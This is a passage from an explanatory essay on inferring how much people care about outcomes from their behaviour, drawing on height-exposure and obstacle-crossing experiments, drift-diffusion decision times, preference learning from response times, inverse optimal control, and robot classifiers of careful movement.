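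People also differ greatly in how they respond to the same drop. In German surveys, 28% of adults reported that heights had distressed them at some point in their lives. Such people can usually recognize that they are more afraid than the danger warrants, but they find it hard to act on that knowledge. An observer who inferred a high risk of death from the way such a person creeps along a safe balcony would disagree with that person's own judgment. *The Effects of Virtual Height Exposure* likewise found that the same virtual heights affected balance differently depending on how well people tolerate heights.

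Even people without a fear of heights vary in how they walk at height. In *Heterogeneities of the perceptual-motor style during locomotion at height*, Wang, Bargiotas and colleagues (2024) had 16 such adults walk on the ground, then along a virtual plank at the height of the 30th floor, then on the ground again. On the plank, about 60% changed the speed of their head, and about 40% changed the speed of the rest of their body. The participants didn't fall into clear groups, such as careful and careless walkers.

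More than 80% of people moved at a different speed on the second ground walk than on the first, although nothing was at stake on either. They may still have been shaken or have got used to the headset. Everyone did the walks in the same order, so it is impossible to tell. An observer who took the first ground walk as the person's normal pace would have attributed some of this change to the height. Wang and colleagues also cite a virtual-reality study in which people walked no more slowly along a high beam than along a low one.

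Fear can change while the danger stays the same. In *Escalating risk-taking is linked to emotional habituation*, people on a similar virtual plank felt at greater risk the further they went, though the drop was equally deep throughout. The study linked taking greater risks over time to a fading emotional response. Hurrying can also hide caution. People who are uncomfortable with heights took shorter, slower steps on a real balcony 20 meters up, but these signs of caution disappeared when they walked fast.

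These differences would also affect a cost model fitted to people standing at height, since its estimate of a fall's severity could reflect their fear instead.

### Fifteen dollars for not touching the obstacles

In Schmitt and colleagues' study, the stakes were money and wasted time instead of height. Sixty young adults walked barefoot along an eight-meter walkway and stepped over a branch, a parking curb, a dowel rod and a rope, about ten times each. Half of them, the control group, were told only to walk at a comfortable pace and step over the obstacle.

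The experimenters told the other half that they would earn $15 if they never touched an obstacle, but that if they touched one, they would lose the money for that obstacle and have to come back another day to repeat all its trials. They repeated the warning before each obstacle. In fact, everyone in this group got the full amount and nobody had to come back.

People who had heard the threat touched an obstacle in 5 of 1,233 crossings (0.41%), compared with 17 of 1,231 (1.38%) in the control group. The control group doesn't seem to have been unusually careless, since Purdue University's *Identifying the behavior that results in tripping over a stationary, visible obstacle* (2016) reports such contacts in about 1% of trials. Most contacts in both groups were with the rope, which was the highest obstacle at 30 centimeters.

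The threatened group lifted their feet higher. The table shows the average gap between the first foot and the top of each obstacle.

| Obstacle | Control group | Group told it could lose money | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch | 122 mm | 162 mm | 40 mm |
| Curb | 96 mm | 124 mm | 28 mm |
| Dowel rod | 147 mm | 186 mm | 39 mm |
| Rope | 134 mm | 192 mm | 58 mm |

The difference for the curb wasn't statistically significant. The second foot, which people can't see as it crosses, also went higher, clearing the rope by 294 millimeters compared with 215. The threatened group took crossing steps that were 5% to 7% longer and started them with the back foot further from the obstacle.

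People crossed the rope at about the same speed with money at stake (0.97 meters per second on average) as without (0.98). Schmitt and colleagues suggest that the threatened group violated Fitts's law by becoming more accurate at the same speed. I don't think they did, because they aimed further from the obstacle and so didn't need more precision. People in the pointing experiments similarly moved their aim away from the penalty circle. For the people crossing the rope, the extra safety took more effort rather than more time.

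The extra height was large compared with the differences between people. For the rope, the standard deviation within each group was 44 millimeters. If clearances follow a bell curve, an observer who knew both groups' averages could correctly guess someone's group from her average clearance about 75% of the time. Such guesses are useful but far from reliable, and they only distinguish some threat from none.

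Foot height is a better measure of the stakes than the number of contacts, because every successful crossing provides a height measurement. If people keep their expected loss constant, as Seddighi and colleagues propose, the failure rates imply that touching an obstacle was about 3.4 times as bad for the threatened group. But with only 22 contacts in total, the ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.3 to 9, even if we treat every crossing as independent.

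### What caused the higher steps

The experiment had only one level of threat. If the $15 was divided evenly among the obstacles, each was worth only a few dollars, plus the trouble of coming back. A version with $1, $10 and $100 at stake could show how foot height changes with the size of the loss.

A more serious problem is that only the threatened group heard that touching an obstacle counted as failure. Some people in the control group may not have minded brushing the rope, and might have stepped just as high if someone had asked them not to touch it, with no money involved. The threatened group was also the only one that expected to earn anything, and it heard the instructions repeatedly. The experiment can't separate the effect of the loss from the effects of a clearer goal, more reminders and the prospect of pay.

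Schmitt and colleagues describe the higher steps as an anxiety-like response, but they didn't measure anxiety, and people can be careful about a few dollars without being afraid. For an observer inferring the stakes, whether the walkers were anxious or only careful matters less than the missing instruction, because care is evidence either way.

Foot height also depends on things other than the stakes. *Navigating multidimensional obstacles* (Jendro, Looper and colleagues, 2026) compared the same control group of young adults with 30 older adults, with an average age of 69. The older adults lifted the toes of their first foot 185 millimeters over the dowel rod, compared with 159 for the young adults, and didn't cross significantly more slowly. Young people raised their feet by a similar additional amount when threatened with a loss. An older person may lift her feet higher because she has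 more to lose from a fall or because she trusts her feet less, and we can't tell which from her clearance alone.

Both age groups also stepped higher over the dowel rod than over the branch, even though the rod was 2 centimeters lower. Jendro and colleagues suggest that people find a dowel rod stranger than obstacles they meet in daily life. An observer should therefore compare people's steps over the same object.

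### Fragile obstacles

People have another reason to avoid touching an obstacle when it can break. Patla and colleagues found in 1996 that people lifted their feet higher over fragile obstacles than over solid ones. This fits the earlier reaching experiments with full and fragile glasses.

A fragile obstacle may give way when kicked, so it may be less likely to trip someone than a solid one. If the walkers had cared only about falling, they should have stepped higher over the solid obstacle. They seem to have been protecting the object, or avoiding the embarrassment of breaking it. Stepping over a fragile obstacle is more like carrying a cup past a laptop than walking at height is, because the person's own safety isn't the main thing at stake.

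Testing whether people's steps also reflect how much an object is worth to them would require obstacles of the same size, shape and fragility that differ in value.

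## Hesitation and the time taken to decide

The woman with the cup may also stop for a moment before she decides which way to go. People may pause because a lot is at stake, but they also pause when two options are about equally good, even if neither matters much. They often reject a terrible option at once, so the length of a pause doesn't reliably show how much is at stake.

### How the drift-diffusion model works

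Psychologists often explain decision times with the *drift-diffusion model*, in which noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches a boundary. Suppose someone is choosing between a left and a right route, and she keeps a running total that starts at zero. Evidence for the left raises the total, and evidence for the right lowers it. She goes left when it reaches *a* and right when it reaches −*a*.

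The total changes by an average of v, the *drift*, in each unit of time. When she chooses by preference, v is how much more she values one route than the other. When she judges a fact, such as whether a gap is wide enough for her hand, v is how clear the evidence is. Random noise also pushes the total up and down, adding a variance of one in each unit of time. Because of this noise, she sometimes picks the worse option, and the same choice can take her longer on one day than on another.

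The boundary a is how much evidence a person requires before deciding. Raising it reduces errors, because noise alone is less likely to push the accumulated evidence to the wrong boundary, but it also slows the decision.

Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, give the two formulas that matter here. The person picks the better option with probability

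1/(1 + e^(−2av))

and takes an average time of

(a/v)·tanh(av)

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 toward 1 as av grows. If the options are equally good, so that v is zero, the average time is a².

The first formula is the same as Boltzmann rationality with β equal to 2a. An observer who sees only choices has to guess β, but one who also sees decision times has a way to measure it.

### The same choices at different speeds

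Consider two people who differ in both drift and boundary.

| | Drift | Boundary | Picks the better option | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| Second person | 0.5 | 2 | 88% | 3.05 |

The choices depend only on av, which is 1 for both people, so telling them apart also requires their decision times. If each choice of the better option counts as 1 and each choice of the worse one as −1, the average choice is tanh(av), or 0.76 for both. Dividing this by the average time gives v/a, which is 1 for the first person and 0.25 for the second. Multiplying v/a by av gives v², so the drifts are 1 and 0.5. The first person's preference is twice as strong, and they need half as much evidence before deciding.

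This works only if the observer knows how noisy the evidence is. If the drift, the boundary and the standard deviation of the noise all doubled, every choice and decision time would stay the same.

The observer also has to subtract the time the person takes to see the options and start moving. Burk, Ingram and colleagues (2014), in *Motor Effort Alters Changes of Mind in Sensorimotor Decision Making*, estimated this time at 0.42 to 0.48 seconds for four people who judged which way dots were moving on a screen. If the times in the table are in seconds and the observer overlooks a delay of 0.42 seconds, she will estimate the first person's drift as 0.80 and boundary as 1.25.

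### How a costly error lengthens a decision

Suppose a unit of time is worth k to the person, and she loses L if she makes the wrong choice. If she knows how clear the evidence is, she can choose the boundary that minimizes her average total cost:

k·(a/v)·tanh(av) + L/(1 + e^(2av))

Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives

L = k·(sinh(2av) + 2av)/v²

where sinh(x) is (e^x − e^(−x))/2. The table shows the result with k and v both equal to 1.

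| Loss from an error | Best boundary | Average time | Chance of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 1 | 0.76 | 12% |
| 31 | 2 | 1.93 | 1.8% |
| 208 | 3 | 2.99 | 0.25% |
| 1,500 | 4 | 4.00 | 0.03% |

People should take longer to decide as the potential loss from an error grows. But once the loss is large, making it seven times larger adds only about one unit of time. At a loss of 208, the time taken for a single decision has a standard deviation of about 1.7 units, so an observer who sees one pause can't reliably tell this loss from one of 1,500.

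A choice between options of similar value can cause the same delay. Someone with a boundary of 1.39 who finds two routes equally good also takes an average of 1.93 units to decide, even if she would lose nothing by picking either. Poor evidence slows people down too. In the experiment by Burk and colleagues, people took longer when fewer of the dots moved together, though an error had the same consequences.

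An observer who saw the same decision many times could tell whether a person pauses because the options are nearly equal or because a mistake would be serious. In this example, someone who pauses because a mistake would be serious chooses the same route 98% of the time, while someone who is indifferent chooses each route half the time. A robot that watches a single demonstration sees only one pause and one choice, so it cannot measure this consistency.

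### When high stakes make a decision faster

The calculation treats the loss from an error as separate from the drift. This makes sense when a person judges a fact. But when she chooses by preference, the loss from picking the worse option is the same difference in value that sets the drift, so a larger difference makes her decide faster.

With a boundary of 1, a drift of 5 leads to a decision in 0.2 seconds, a drift of 50 in 0.02 seconds and a drift of 100 in 0.01 seconds. The last two differ by 10 milliseconds. Burk and colleagues estimated that the time people spent on seeing and starting to move varied from trial to trial, with a standard deviation of 23 to 61 milliseconds. An observer would therefore struggle to tell a terrible option from one twice as bad, because people reject both almost immediately.

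The laptop could make the woman decide faster or more slowly. Its value makes it easy to choose between swinging the cup over it and taking the cup around, but gives her a reason to look for longer when she is judging whether the cup will fit through a gap beside it.

A person carrying coffee toward a gap may not hesitate even when the danger is real. She would spill the coffee if she went through a gap that was too narrow, but would lose only a few seconds if she went around one that was wide enough, so she should want much more evidence before going through than before going around. Burk and colleagues give the similar example of doctors who accept many false alarms in breast screening to avoid missing a rare cancer.

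Suppose she sets the boundary at 3 for going through and 0.5 for going around, with a drift of 1 toward the right answer. If the gap is too narrow, she decides in 0.49 units on average, compared with 0.76 if both boundaries were 1. If the gap is wide enough, she takes 1.71 units on average. Her fear of a spill makes her quicker to avoid a dangerous gap and slower to use a safe one. An observer who took the longer pause as a sign of danger would think the safe gap was the more dangerous one.

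### How far people adjust the boundary

Burk and colleagues write that people's criterion for ending a decision is well known to trade speed against accuracy, and that theorists commonly assume it depends on the penalty for errors. This supports the idea that people raise the criterion when the penalty is larger, but doesn't show by how much.

People also set different boundaries when the task is the same. After weeks of training, the boundaries of the four people who judged the dots ranged from 0.47 to 0.83. If they all had a drift of 1 and valued time equally, the formula would imply that an error was about twice as bad for the person with the highest boundary as for the person with the lowest. But they had all received the same instructions and feedback, so the difference probably reflects habit or temperament, or how much each minded being wrong or waiting.

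The effort of carrying out a choice also matters. In *Reaching Distance Influences Perceptual Decisions*, people needed more evidence to choose an answer when they had to reach further to give it. Someone might therefore hesitate before taking the long way around a laptop because the detour takes more effort.

To measure the effect of stakes, an experimenter could keep the evidence and the movement the same and vary only the points lost for a wrong answer, over at least three levels. She could then fit a boundary at each level and compare it with the best possible boundary. The results might well differ between subjects, since the three monkeys that reached for a jackpot didn't all change their reaction times in the same direction.

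### Learning preferences from response times

Developers who train language models on people's choices between two answers could also record how long each choice takes, with no extra work for the labelers. Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, note that even experiments that weren't designed to study response times often have time stamps from which researchers can recover them.

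In principle, dividing the average choice by the average time gives the strength of a preference. But a labeler usually sees each pair of answers only once, so a program has to estimate the average time from other pairs, and any error in that estimate carries over to the estimated preference. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis designed a training objective in which small errors in the estimated times almost cancel out. In one set of simulations with an unknown boundary, their method lost 14% to 20% less value through wrong choices than a method that learned from choices alone. A simpler method that used times without this protection did nearly as well, so most of the gain came from using the times.

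They also tested the method on a dataset of about 500,000 text-to-image examples. An existing scoring model represented people's taste, and a drift-diffusion model generated both the choices and the decision times. The method again did better than using choices alone, which shows that it works if people decide as the model assumes.

When the boundary is unknown, the method recovers only the strength of a preference divided by the boundary. This is harmless if the boundary never changes. But suppose a labeler doubles her boundary for medical questions because a wrong answer could injure someone. The method would then estimate her preferences at half their true strength on those questions, where the stakes are highest.

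In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) estimate the boundary from response times. They rely mostly on the fastest answers, because how rare these are depends mainly on how far away the boundary is. They prove that, with enough data, this method recovers a group's average preference even if each person is anonymous and makes only one choice. The proof requires everyone to share the same boundary, and they acknowledge that caution may vary between people and over time.

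The test used 13,793 choices that 98 people had made between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. The method estimated two numbers, one for how much people care about money and one for how much they care about delay. Together, these form an arrow whose direction shows the balance between the two. With 5,000 choices, the estimated arrow was about 3.6 degrees from the target, compared with about 6.5 degrees when it was estimated from choices alone. This is a modest improvement, because the estimate from choices alone was already close. The test compared only the arrow's direction, not its length, which would have shown how strong the preferences were.

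### Results with real people

The most encouraging result with real response times comes from *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026). They trained GPT-2, a language model, to predict a new person's choices from a few examples without further training. The data came from 42 people who chose between pairs of foods, knowing they would get a random food from the pair they chose. Each person had rated all the foods beforehand.

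The table shows how often the model correctly predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data.

| Examples from the new person | Choices only | Choices and times |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58.1% | 60.5% |
| 8 | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| 16 | 63.1% | 70.5% |

The gain was larger in simulations, where accuracy for an unfamiliar kind of person rose from 69.4% to 87.5%, but accuracy for familiar kinds of people fell slightly, from 92.5% to 90.5%. Sun and colleagues also prove that a simplified version of the model can't adapt correctly to every new person from choices alone, even with unlimited examples. It can with response times, but the proof uses times averaged across many people who share the same preferences. They note that reliable response times may be hard to collect.

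*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) assumes only that, within a group of similar comparisons by one labeler, a faster answer usually means a stronger preference. This is a weaker assumption than the drift-diffusion model makes. The method sorts each group by response time and trains a model to reproduce the order. With simulated times, it matched training on choices alone while using 61% to 83% of the data.

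Kaufmann and colleagues tested real response times on a dataset in which 227 people had compared answers from language models. A model trained with the comparisons sorted by response time scored 47.2% on a separate benchmark, compared with 52.6% for a model trained on the choices alone. Sorting the comparisons at random gave 47.7%, so the real times were no more useful than random numbers. The method itself did not cause the poor result, because sorting by how strongly four labelers agreed raised the score to 55.6%.

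The response times seem to reflect mostly how long labelers spent reading. Within each labeler's work, response time had a typical correlation of 0.47 with the length of the texts but only −0.08 with how strongly labelers agreed. The recorded times also included time spent answering further questions, such as how strong the preference was and why. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that a simpler procedure might give better results. The food experiment was much simpler, which may be why its response times helped.

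A robot demonstration is probably more like the second case. The time before a person moves a cup includes time spent looking for a place to put it and, if the robot is remote-controlled, working out which way to push the lever. None of the tests on real response times checked whether the estimated strength of a preference was the right size, so even the successful ones don't show that decision times can measure severity.

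### Changing course during a reach

People don't always finish deciding before they move. In the experiment by Burk and colleagues, people answered by moving a handle to a target on the left or right, and the dots disappeared as soon as they started moving. Even so, people sometimes headed toward one target and then swerved to the other.

The delay between seeing and moving can explain why people sometimes change their minds during a movement. When the hand starts to move, the brain still has about 0.4 seconds of evidence that arrived too late to affect the first choice. If this evidence favors the other option strongly enough, the person changes her mind. The changes mostly corrected errors, and *Metacognition in human decision-making* describes an earlier experiment with the same pattern. An observer who measured only the pause before a movement would miss this later part of the decision.

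Burk and colleagues then made it harder to switch by moving the targets further apart. With the targets closest together, people changed their minds on 1% to 5% of trials. Moving the targets apart reduced this by up to 90%, with a clear reduction in three of the four people. A force that resisted crossing from one side to the other made no significant difference, perhaps because it was too weak. People took about as long to make their first choice as before and were about as accurate, so the extra effort seems to have affected only their willingness to reverse that choice. It's unclear from the experiment whether they demanded stronger evidence before switching or stopped considering the evidence sooner.

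People sometimes change their minds even when no new evidence arrives after the first decision, as Atiya, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2020) found in *Changes-of-mind in the absence of new post-decision evidence*. Most of these changes followed a slow start, which suggests that the person was unsure from the beginning. Cos, Pezzulo and Cisek (2021), in *Changes of Mind after Movement Onset Depend on the State of the Motor System*, pushed people's arms off course while they reached for targets with uneven rewards. Whether people switched targets depended partly on the state of their motor system.

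A swerve is better evidence of doubt than of high stakes. It shows that the person thought the correction was worth the effort, but someone who keeps going may have cared just as much about the same error and found it harder to turn back. A sudden change of direction could spill a full cup, for example, so a person might turn back less often when the cup is full and she has more to lose.

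## Recovering a person's costs from recorded movement

With *inverse optimal control*, researchers look for the costs, such as effort, speed and error, that would make a recorded movement the best one the person could have chosen. They use the whole movement because a single feature, such as a pause or a swerve, can have many causes.

### How the procedure works

*Reliability of Single-Level Equality-Constrained Inverse Optimal Control* (Bečanović, Jovanović and Bonnet, 2024) describes the usual procedure as one search inside another. The researcher chooses a model of the body, such as two rods for the upper arm and forearm, lists the costs the person might be trying to keep low, and gives each cost a weight. The inner search finds the simulated movement with the lowest weighted total. The outer search compares that movement with the recording, changes the weights and repeats the inner search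 until the two movements are as close as possible.

Different costs can lead to different movements. When Bečanović and colleagues minimized only torque, the turning force at the joints, their simulated arm first swung backward and used gravity to gain speed. When they minimized only the speed of the hand, the hand moved in a straight line.

Suppose someone is leaning forward by x centimeters and straightens up at speed u. At each moment, the lean adds q·x² to her total cost and the correction adds r·u², where q and r are the weights we want to estimate. The speed that minimizes her total cost is √(q/r)·x. If her lean halves every second in the recording, √(q/r) is about 0.69 and q/r is about 0.48. If it halves every half-second, q/r is about 1.9, or four times as large.

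The recording can't determine q and r separately, because multiplying both by ten leaves the best movement unchanged, just as it does with rewards. *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse Linear Quadratic Regulation* (Yu and Ni, 2026) deals with this by fixing the sum of the effort weights in advance. Other researchers set one weight to 1 and measure the others against it.

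### Fitting costs to people standing at height

*Fear and Anxiety Differentially Reweight Control Objectives* (Koosha, Hahne and colleagues, 2026) uses this procedure to test whether a threat changes people's costs. Participants stood still in virtual reality for seven 60-second trials, four on flat ground and three on a platform about 20 meters up, while a Kinect depth camera recorded their joints. The analysis covers the nine people with complete recordings. It uses 3 seconds from each person's first trial at height and 3 seconds from the ground trial just before it.

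The model body is seen from the side and has an ankle, a knee and a hip. It has separate costs for moving the center of mass away from its average position, turning the joints quickly, and using torque, which stands for effort. Koosha and colleagues set the weight on the center-of-mass cost to 1 and fitted the other two weights separately for ground and height. The table shows the weights for their example participant. Its last row rescales the height weights so that the effort weight matches its ground value.

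| | Center of mass | Joint speed | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground | 1 | 0.8 | 0.001 |
| Height, as reported | 1 | 1.1 | 0.000001 |
| Height, rescaled | 1,000 | 1,100 | 0.001 |

Both height rows predict exactly the same movement. The reported weights imply that effort became a thousand times less important to this person, while the rescaled weights imply that effort mattered as much as before but swaying became at least a thousand times worse. Someone measuring the stakes might prefer the rescaled version, but the recording fits both equally well.

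The factor of a thousand is also very uncertain. In this model, a center of mass that is 1 millimeter out of place adds 1 to the cost at each step. At height, an ankle torque of 30 newton-meters, about what it takes to hold a slight forward lean, adds only 0.0009, so making the weight on effort ten times larger or smaller would hardly change the simulated movement.

The model would also miss an obvious kind of care, leaning away from the drop. Koosha and colleagues took the target position of the center of mass from the person's own average in each condition. If someone leaned away, her new position would become the target, so the wider margin wouldn't add to any of her costs.

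### Differences between participants

Most of the nine participants changed as the example did, putting more weight on joint speed and less on effort. Some did the reverse, and others put less weight on both. Because the body model and search settings were identical in both conditions, Koosha and colleagues conclude that these differences reflect people's strategies "rather than estimation noise."

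With identical settings, the analysis treats the two conditions the same way, but the recordings can still differ by chance. In the same way, someone who steps twice onto the same unreliable scale may get two different weights.

A better test would be to fit two ground trials from the same person and see how much the weights change when the height stays the same. Researchers could also fit several 3-second windows from one trial. Koosha and colleagues report neither comparison, but they added their code and data to the study's online record in May 2026, so others could make both comparisons.

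Noise might produce the reported pattern. Penalties on joint speed and on effort both tend to make the simulated body move more gently. Underestimating one weight can therefore partly offset overestimating the other, so fitting errors would often push the two weights in opposite directions, which is how most participants' weights changed. If chance decided which weight went up, at least five of nine people would match the example half the time.

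The fit was also loose. On average, the simulated center of mass was off by about 1.8 millimeters on the ground and 1.4 at height. Koosha and colleagues had scaled this error by 1 millimeter, based on variability in pilot recordings. If the nine participants swayed by a similar amount, a model of a person standing perfectly still might have fitted their center of mass just as well.

The study also compared seven features of the fits with fear of heights, two kinds of anxiety and heart rate. People with more fear of heights tended to put more weight on joint speed when they were high up, while more anxious people tended to put more weight on effort. But these comparisons gave 28 correlations among nine people, with no correction for the number of comparisons. Even if nothing were related, one or two of the 28 would probably pass the usual 5% test. The difference between fear and anxiety is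 an interesting hypothesis, but the study is too small to establish it.

### Separating costs from noise

Koosha and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out noise in the senses and muscles. This is a serious gap for a study of sway, because without this noise a body would settle at its target, whereas real people keep swaying.

Suppose random pushes keep disturbing the person who is straightening up. The variance of her lean is then s/(2k), where s is the strength of the pushes and k is √(q/r), the rate at which she corrects. If the variance halves, the pushes may have become half as strong, or she may be correcting twice as fast, which would mean q/r has quadrupled. We can tell which by measuring how quickly each lean fades, because it fades sooner only if she corrects faster.

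Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf (2021), in *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics*, developed a way to infer a person's costs from recorded movement when noise grows with the strength of the movement command, as it does in people. For each set of cost weights, they calculate how probable the whole recording would be. They also have to estimate where the person thought her hand was, because she acts on that belief, which the observer can't see.

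In simulated reaches, their estimates of the weights had a typical error of 0.027 on a logarithmic scale. When they left out the command-dependent noise, the error rose to 1.766. If these are natural logarithms, the first error is about 3% and the second is nearly sixfold. They assumed, though, that the observer already knew how noisy the person was. The only real reaches they analyzed came from a monkey, and nobody knows its true weights.

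Later work estimates the noise as well as the costs. Straub, Koeppl and colleagues (2023) tested such a method on simulated reaches in *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty*. The median error in the estimated costs and noise levels was 11%, compared with 93% for a method that didn't model what the person could see.

They also simulated an agent that could judge its position better near a light, so it went toward the light before going to its target. The older method wrongly inferred that the agent liked being near the light, while the new one correctly identified poor vision as the cause of the detour. Someone carrying a cup might similarly slow down beside a laptop because the light is bad there.

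Poor information could also explain some of the stiffening at height. *Stochastic Optimal Feedforward-Feedback Control for Partially Observable Sensorimotor Systems* (2026) shows that tensing opposing muscles can be the best strategy when the senses are very noisy, even though it takes effort. People on a high balcony get less visual information about their own sway, so they might stiffen even if they thought a fall would do no more harm than usual. Anyone fitting a model without noise would have to attribute the stiffening to a change in their costs.

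The best check with real people comes from Straub and Rothkopf (2022), in *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics*. They analyzed recordings of three people following a moving blob with a computer mouse. The same people had also judged the blob's position in a standard test that required hardly any movement, which gave a separate measurement of how well they could see it.

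At all but the faintest contrast, a model that ignored the costs and variability of moving estimated participants' visual uncertainty at an average of 3.46 times the value from the standard test. The full model reduced this factor to 2.39, which is a real improvement but still not very reassuring. The two tests may also measure slightly different things. The cost estimates can't be checked in this way, because nobody has separately measured how much each person minded moving the mouse.

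The full model also allowed people to be wrong about how the blob moved. Two of the three people seem to have expected it to keep going in the same direction, but it moved at random. An observer who assumed they understood the task would have had to explain the resulting movements some other way.

### Weights that change during a movement

People may also care about different things at different points in a movement. In *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues fitted weights for seven costs to recordings of people reaching toward a vertical bar. With the same weights throughout, the simulated joint angles were off by an average of 10.4 degrees. Dividing the reach into eight parts with separate weights reduced this to 5.6 degrees. The error was about 8 degrees on reaches not used in the fitting,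 including those of a second person.

A larger study, *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues, 2026), used 15 people and five starting postures. Weights that were fitted separately to each person and posture and could change during the reach gave an average error of 9.59 degrees, compared with 15.44 for weights that stayed the same. The closer fit is not surprising, because the changing weights included a new set of seven for every two frames of the recording. Each frame contains two joint angles and two joint speeds, so the model had almost as many weights to adjust as there were measurements in one reach.

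More convincingly, one set of changing weights shared by all 15 people still did better than constant weights fitted to each person. It did better from all five starting postures, though the difference was less than a degree for two of them.

The weight on joint acceleration was highest near the beginning and end of the reach. Mehrdad and colleagues attribute the rise at the end to the need to stop precisely at the target. In principle, a similar fit could show that someone carrying a cup becomes more careful near a laptop. An observer would have to compare that trip with one where a spill would do no harm, since the weight also rises at the end of an ordinary reach with little at stake.

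The recordings came from *Evidence for Composite Cost Functions in Arm Movement Planning* (Berret, Chiovetto and colleagues, 2011), which found that a mixture of energy and smoothness best fitted the same kind of movement, whereas the 2026 analysis gave energy little importance. Mehrdad and colleagues suggest that the older fit was so poor that many mixtures of costs would have done equally well. Their own fit has errors of nearly 10 degrees, so their weights may have the same problem.

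Weights that reproduce a movement closely can still be wrong. Bečanović and colleagues simulated a reach with known weights, added noise, and tried to recover the weights from the noisy movement. At some noise levels, the recovered weights didn't match the originals well, even though they produced a movement that did. They think this happened because penalties on joint speed and on *jerk*, the rate at which acceleration changes, favor similar movements. They fitted only one reach at a time and suggest that fitting several together would help.

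The researcher may also have left an important cost off the list. Bečanović, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the Quality of a Set of Basis Functions*, propose finding the movement closest to the recording that any mixture of the listed costs could produce. If even that movement is far from the recording, the list is wrong. But a list can pass this test and still omit what the person cares about most, if the other costs produce similar movements.

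### From a weight to the severity of a fall

Koosha and colleagues' list of three costs doesn't include falling. All three arise while the person is standing, and nobody fell during the recordings. Someone who thinks a fall would be terrible may behave as if swaying itself had a higher cost, but the weight on swaying doesn't measure how bad the fall would be.

Suppose a person minds leaning forward only because she could fall. Her lean at any moment follows a bell curve with a spread of s, and she falls if it exceeds D. An observer who leaves out the fall could instead fit a weight q on her squared lean. This weight gives her the same reason to sway slightly less as a loss from falling of

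L = 2q·s³·√(2π)·e^(D²/(2s²)) / D

If q is 1 and D is 4 centimeters, the loss is about 3,700 when s is 1 centimeter and about 172,000 when s is 0.8 centimeters. An observer who misjudged her sway by 2 millimeters would therefore misestimate the loss from the fall by a factor of 46, even with a perfect estimate of the weight.

Adding the fall to the list of costs would be more sensible, but it wouldn't remove this problem. The estimate would still depend on how likely she thought an extreme lean was, and the recording contains few or no such leans. Her attitude to risk would also affect the fitted weights, just as people's attitudes to risk affected how strongly they corrected the drifting ball.

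An experimenter could instead measure how the weights change with known losses, as she could with foot height. She would have to fit the weights several times for each size of loss to see how much they vary by chance. If making the loss ten times larger reliably changed a person's weights by a certain amount, an observer could use that relationship to estimate other losses of a similar size in the same task. A serious injury would be far outside the range she had tested.

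## Robots and people judging how careful a movement is

Fitting a cost model requires a detailed recording of the body and a list of everything the person might care about. Some roboticists take a simpler approach and train a computer to tell careful movements from ordinary ones by showing it many examples of both. People also make such judgments when they watch someone carry a cup, though they can use what they know about objects such as cups and laptops as well as the movement itself.

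### Glasses of water and glasses of coins

In *Careful with That! Observation of Human Movements to Estimate Objects Properties* (2021), Lastrico, Carfì and colleagues had 15 people move four plastic glasses between a table and two shelves. Two glasses were full to the brim with water, and the other two held coins and screws but no water. Each pair had one glass weighing 167 grams and one weighing 667 grams, so a program couldn't identify the full glasses by weight alone.

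The researchers calculated the hand's speed and how sharply its path curved at each moment. They trained a neural network on data from all but one person, tested it on that person, and repeated this for each person. The network distinguished water from coins with about 92% accuracy using a motion tracker and 91% using a robot's low-resolution camera. It was much less accurate at distinguishing heavy glasses from light ones, scoring 62% with the tracker and 54% with the camera, where guessing would give 50%.

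The figures for water leave out one volunteer who was careful with everything. This person typically took 2.04 seconds to move a glass without water, compared with 1.47 for the others. Using data from the motion tracker, the network was right about this volunteer's movements only 52% of the time. The network had learned how slowly other people move when they are careful, but it had no record of this person's ordinary pace.

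Lastrico and colleagues then had iCub, a humanoid robot, judge movements live. A program measured how the image shifted from one camera frame to the next and turned this into a single speed, 15 times a second. Whenever the speed stayed above a threshold for at least a second, the program passed the whole series of speeds to a small neural network designed for sequences. The network typically labeled the movement as careful or not careful about 0.14 seconds after the movement ended.

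Eleven new people tested the system. When they moved glasses to and from shelves, as in the training data, it scored 73% on a measure that combines missed and false detections. New lighting and a new camera angle probably made this harder, since the earlier network had worked well with new people. The system did best on a task that was not in its training data, on a table where columns stood in the way. It labeled 78 of 96 movements correctly there, which is the 81.3% mentioned at the start.

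The program recognized only 2.5% of the careful movements when they covered about 40 centimeters across a table without obstacles. It relied on speed, and people took about as long to move water as coins there. Lastrico and colleagues suggest that people either took no special care or showed it in some other way, such as where they looked. People stepping over a rope with money at stake did take care without slowing down. Carrying a cup across a desk is also a short movement, so the woman may slow down noticeably only if the laptop is in her way.

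### Handing over full and empty cups

Ferreira Duarte, Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues, in *From human action understanding to robot action execution*, recorded six men handing another person a red cup, a soft plastic cup and a champagne cup, each either empty or 90% full of water. They used three of the men's movements to learn two models of wrist speed at each distance from the meeting point, one for full cups and one for empty ones.

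The classifier starts with neither label favored and compares the wrist's speed with both models' predictions at every moment. Suppose the model for full cups predicts 0.4 meters per second at some point, and the model for empty cups predicts 0.7. If the wrist is moving at 0.5, the classifier shifts toward "careful". It keeps shifting until it settles on one label, usually early in the movement, when the two kinds of handover differ most.

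In another test, four new people placed a new cup on a shelf. The classifier labeled 93% of the movements with a full cup as careful and 80% of those with an empty cup as not careful. A robot arm then kept the cup level if the label was "careful" and otherwise moved it in whatever way was easiest, which would spill the water from a full cup.

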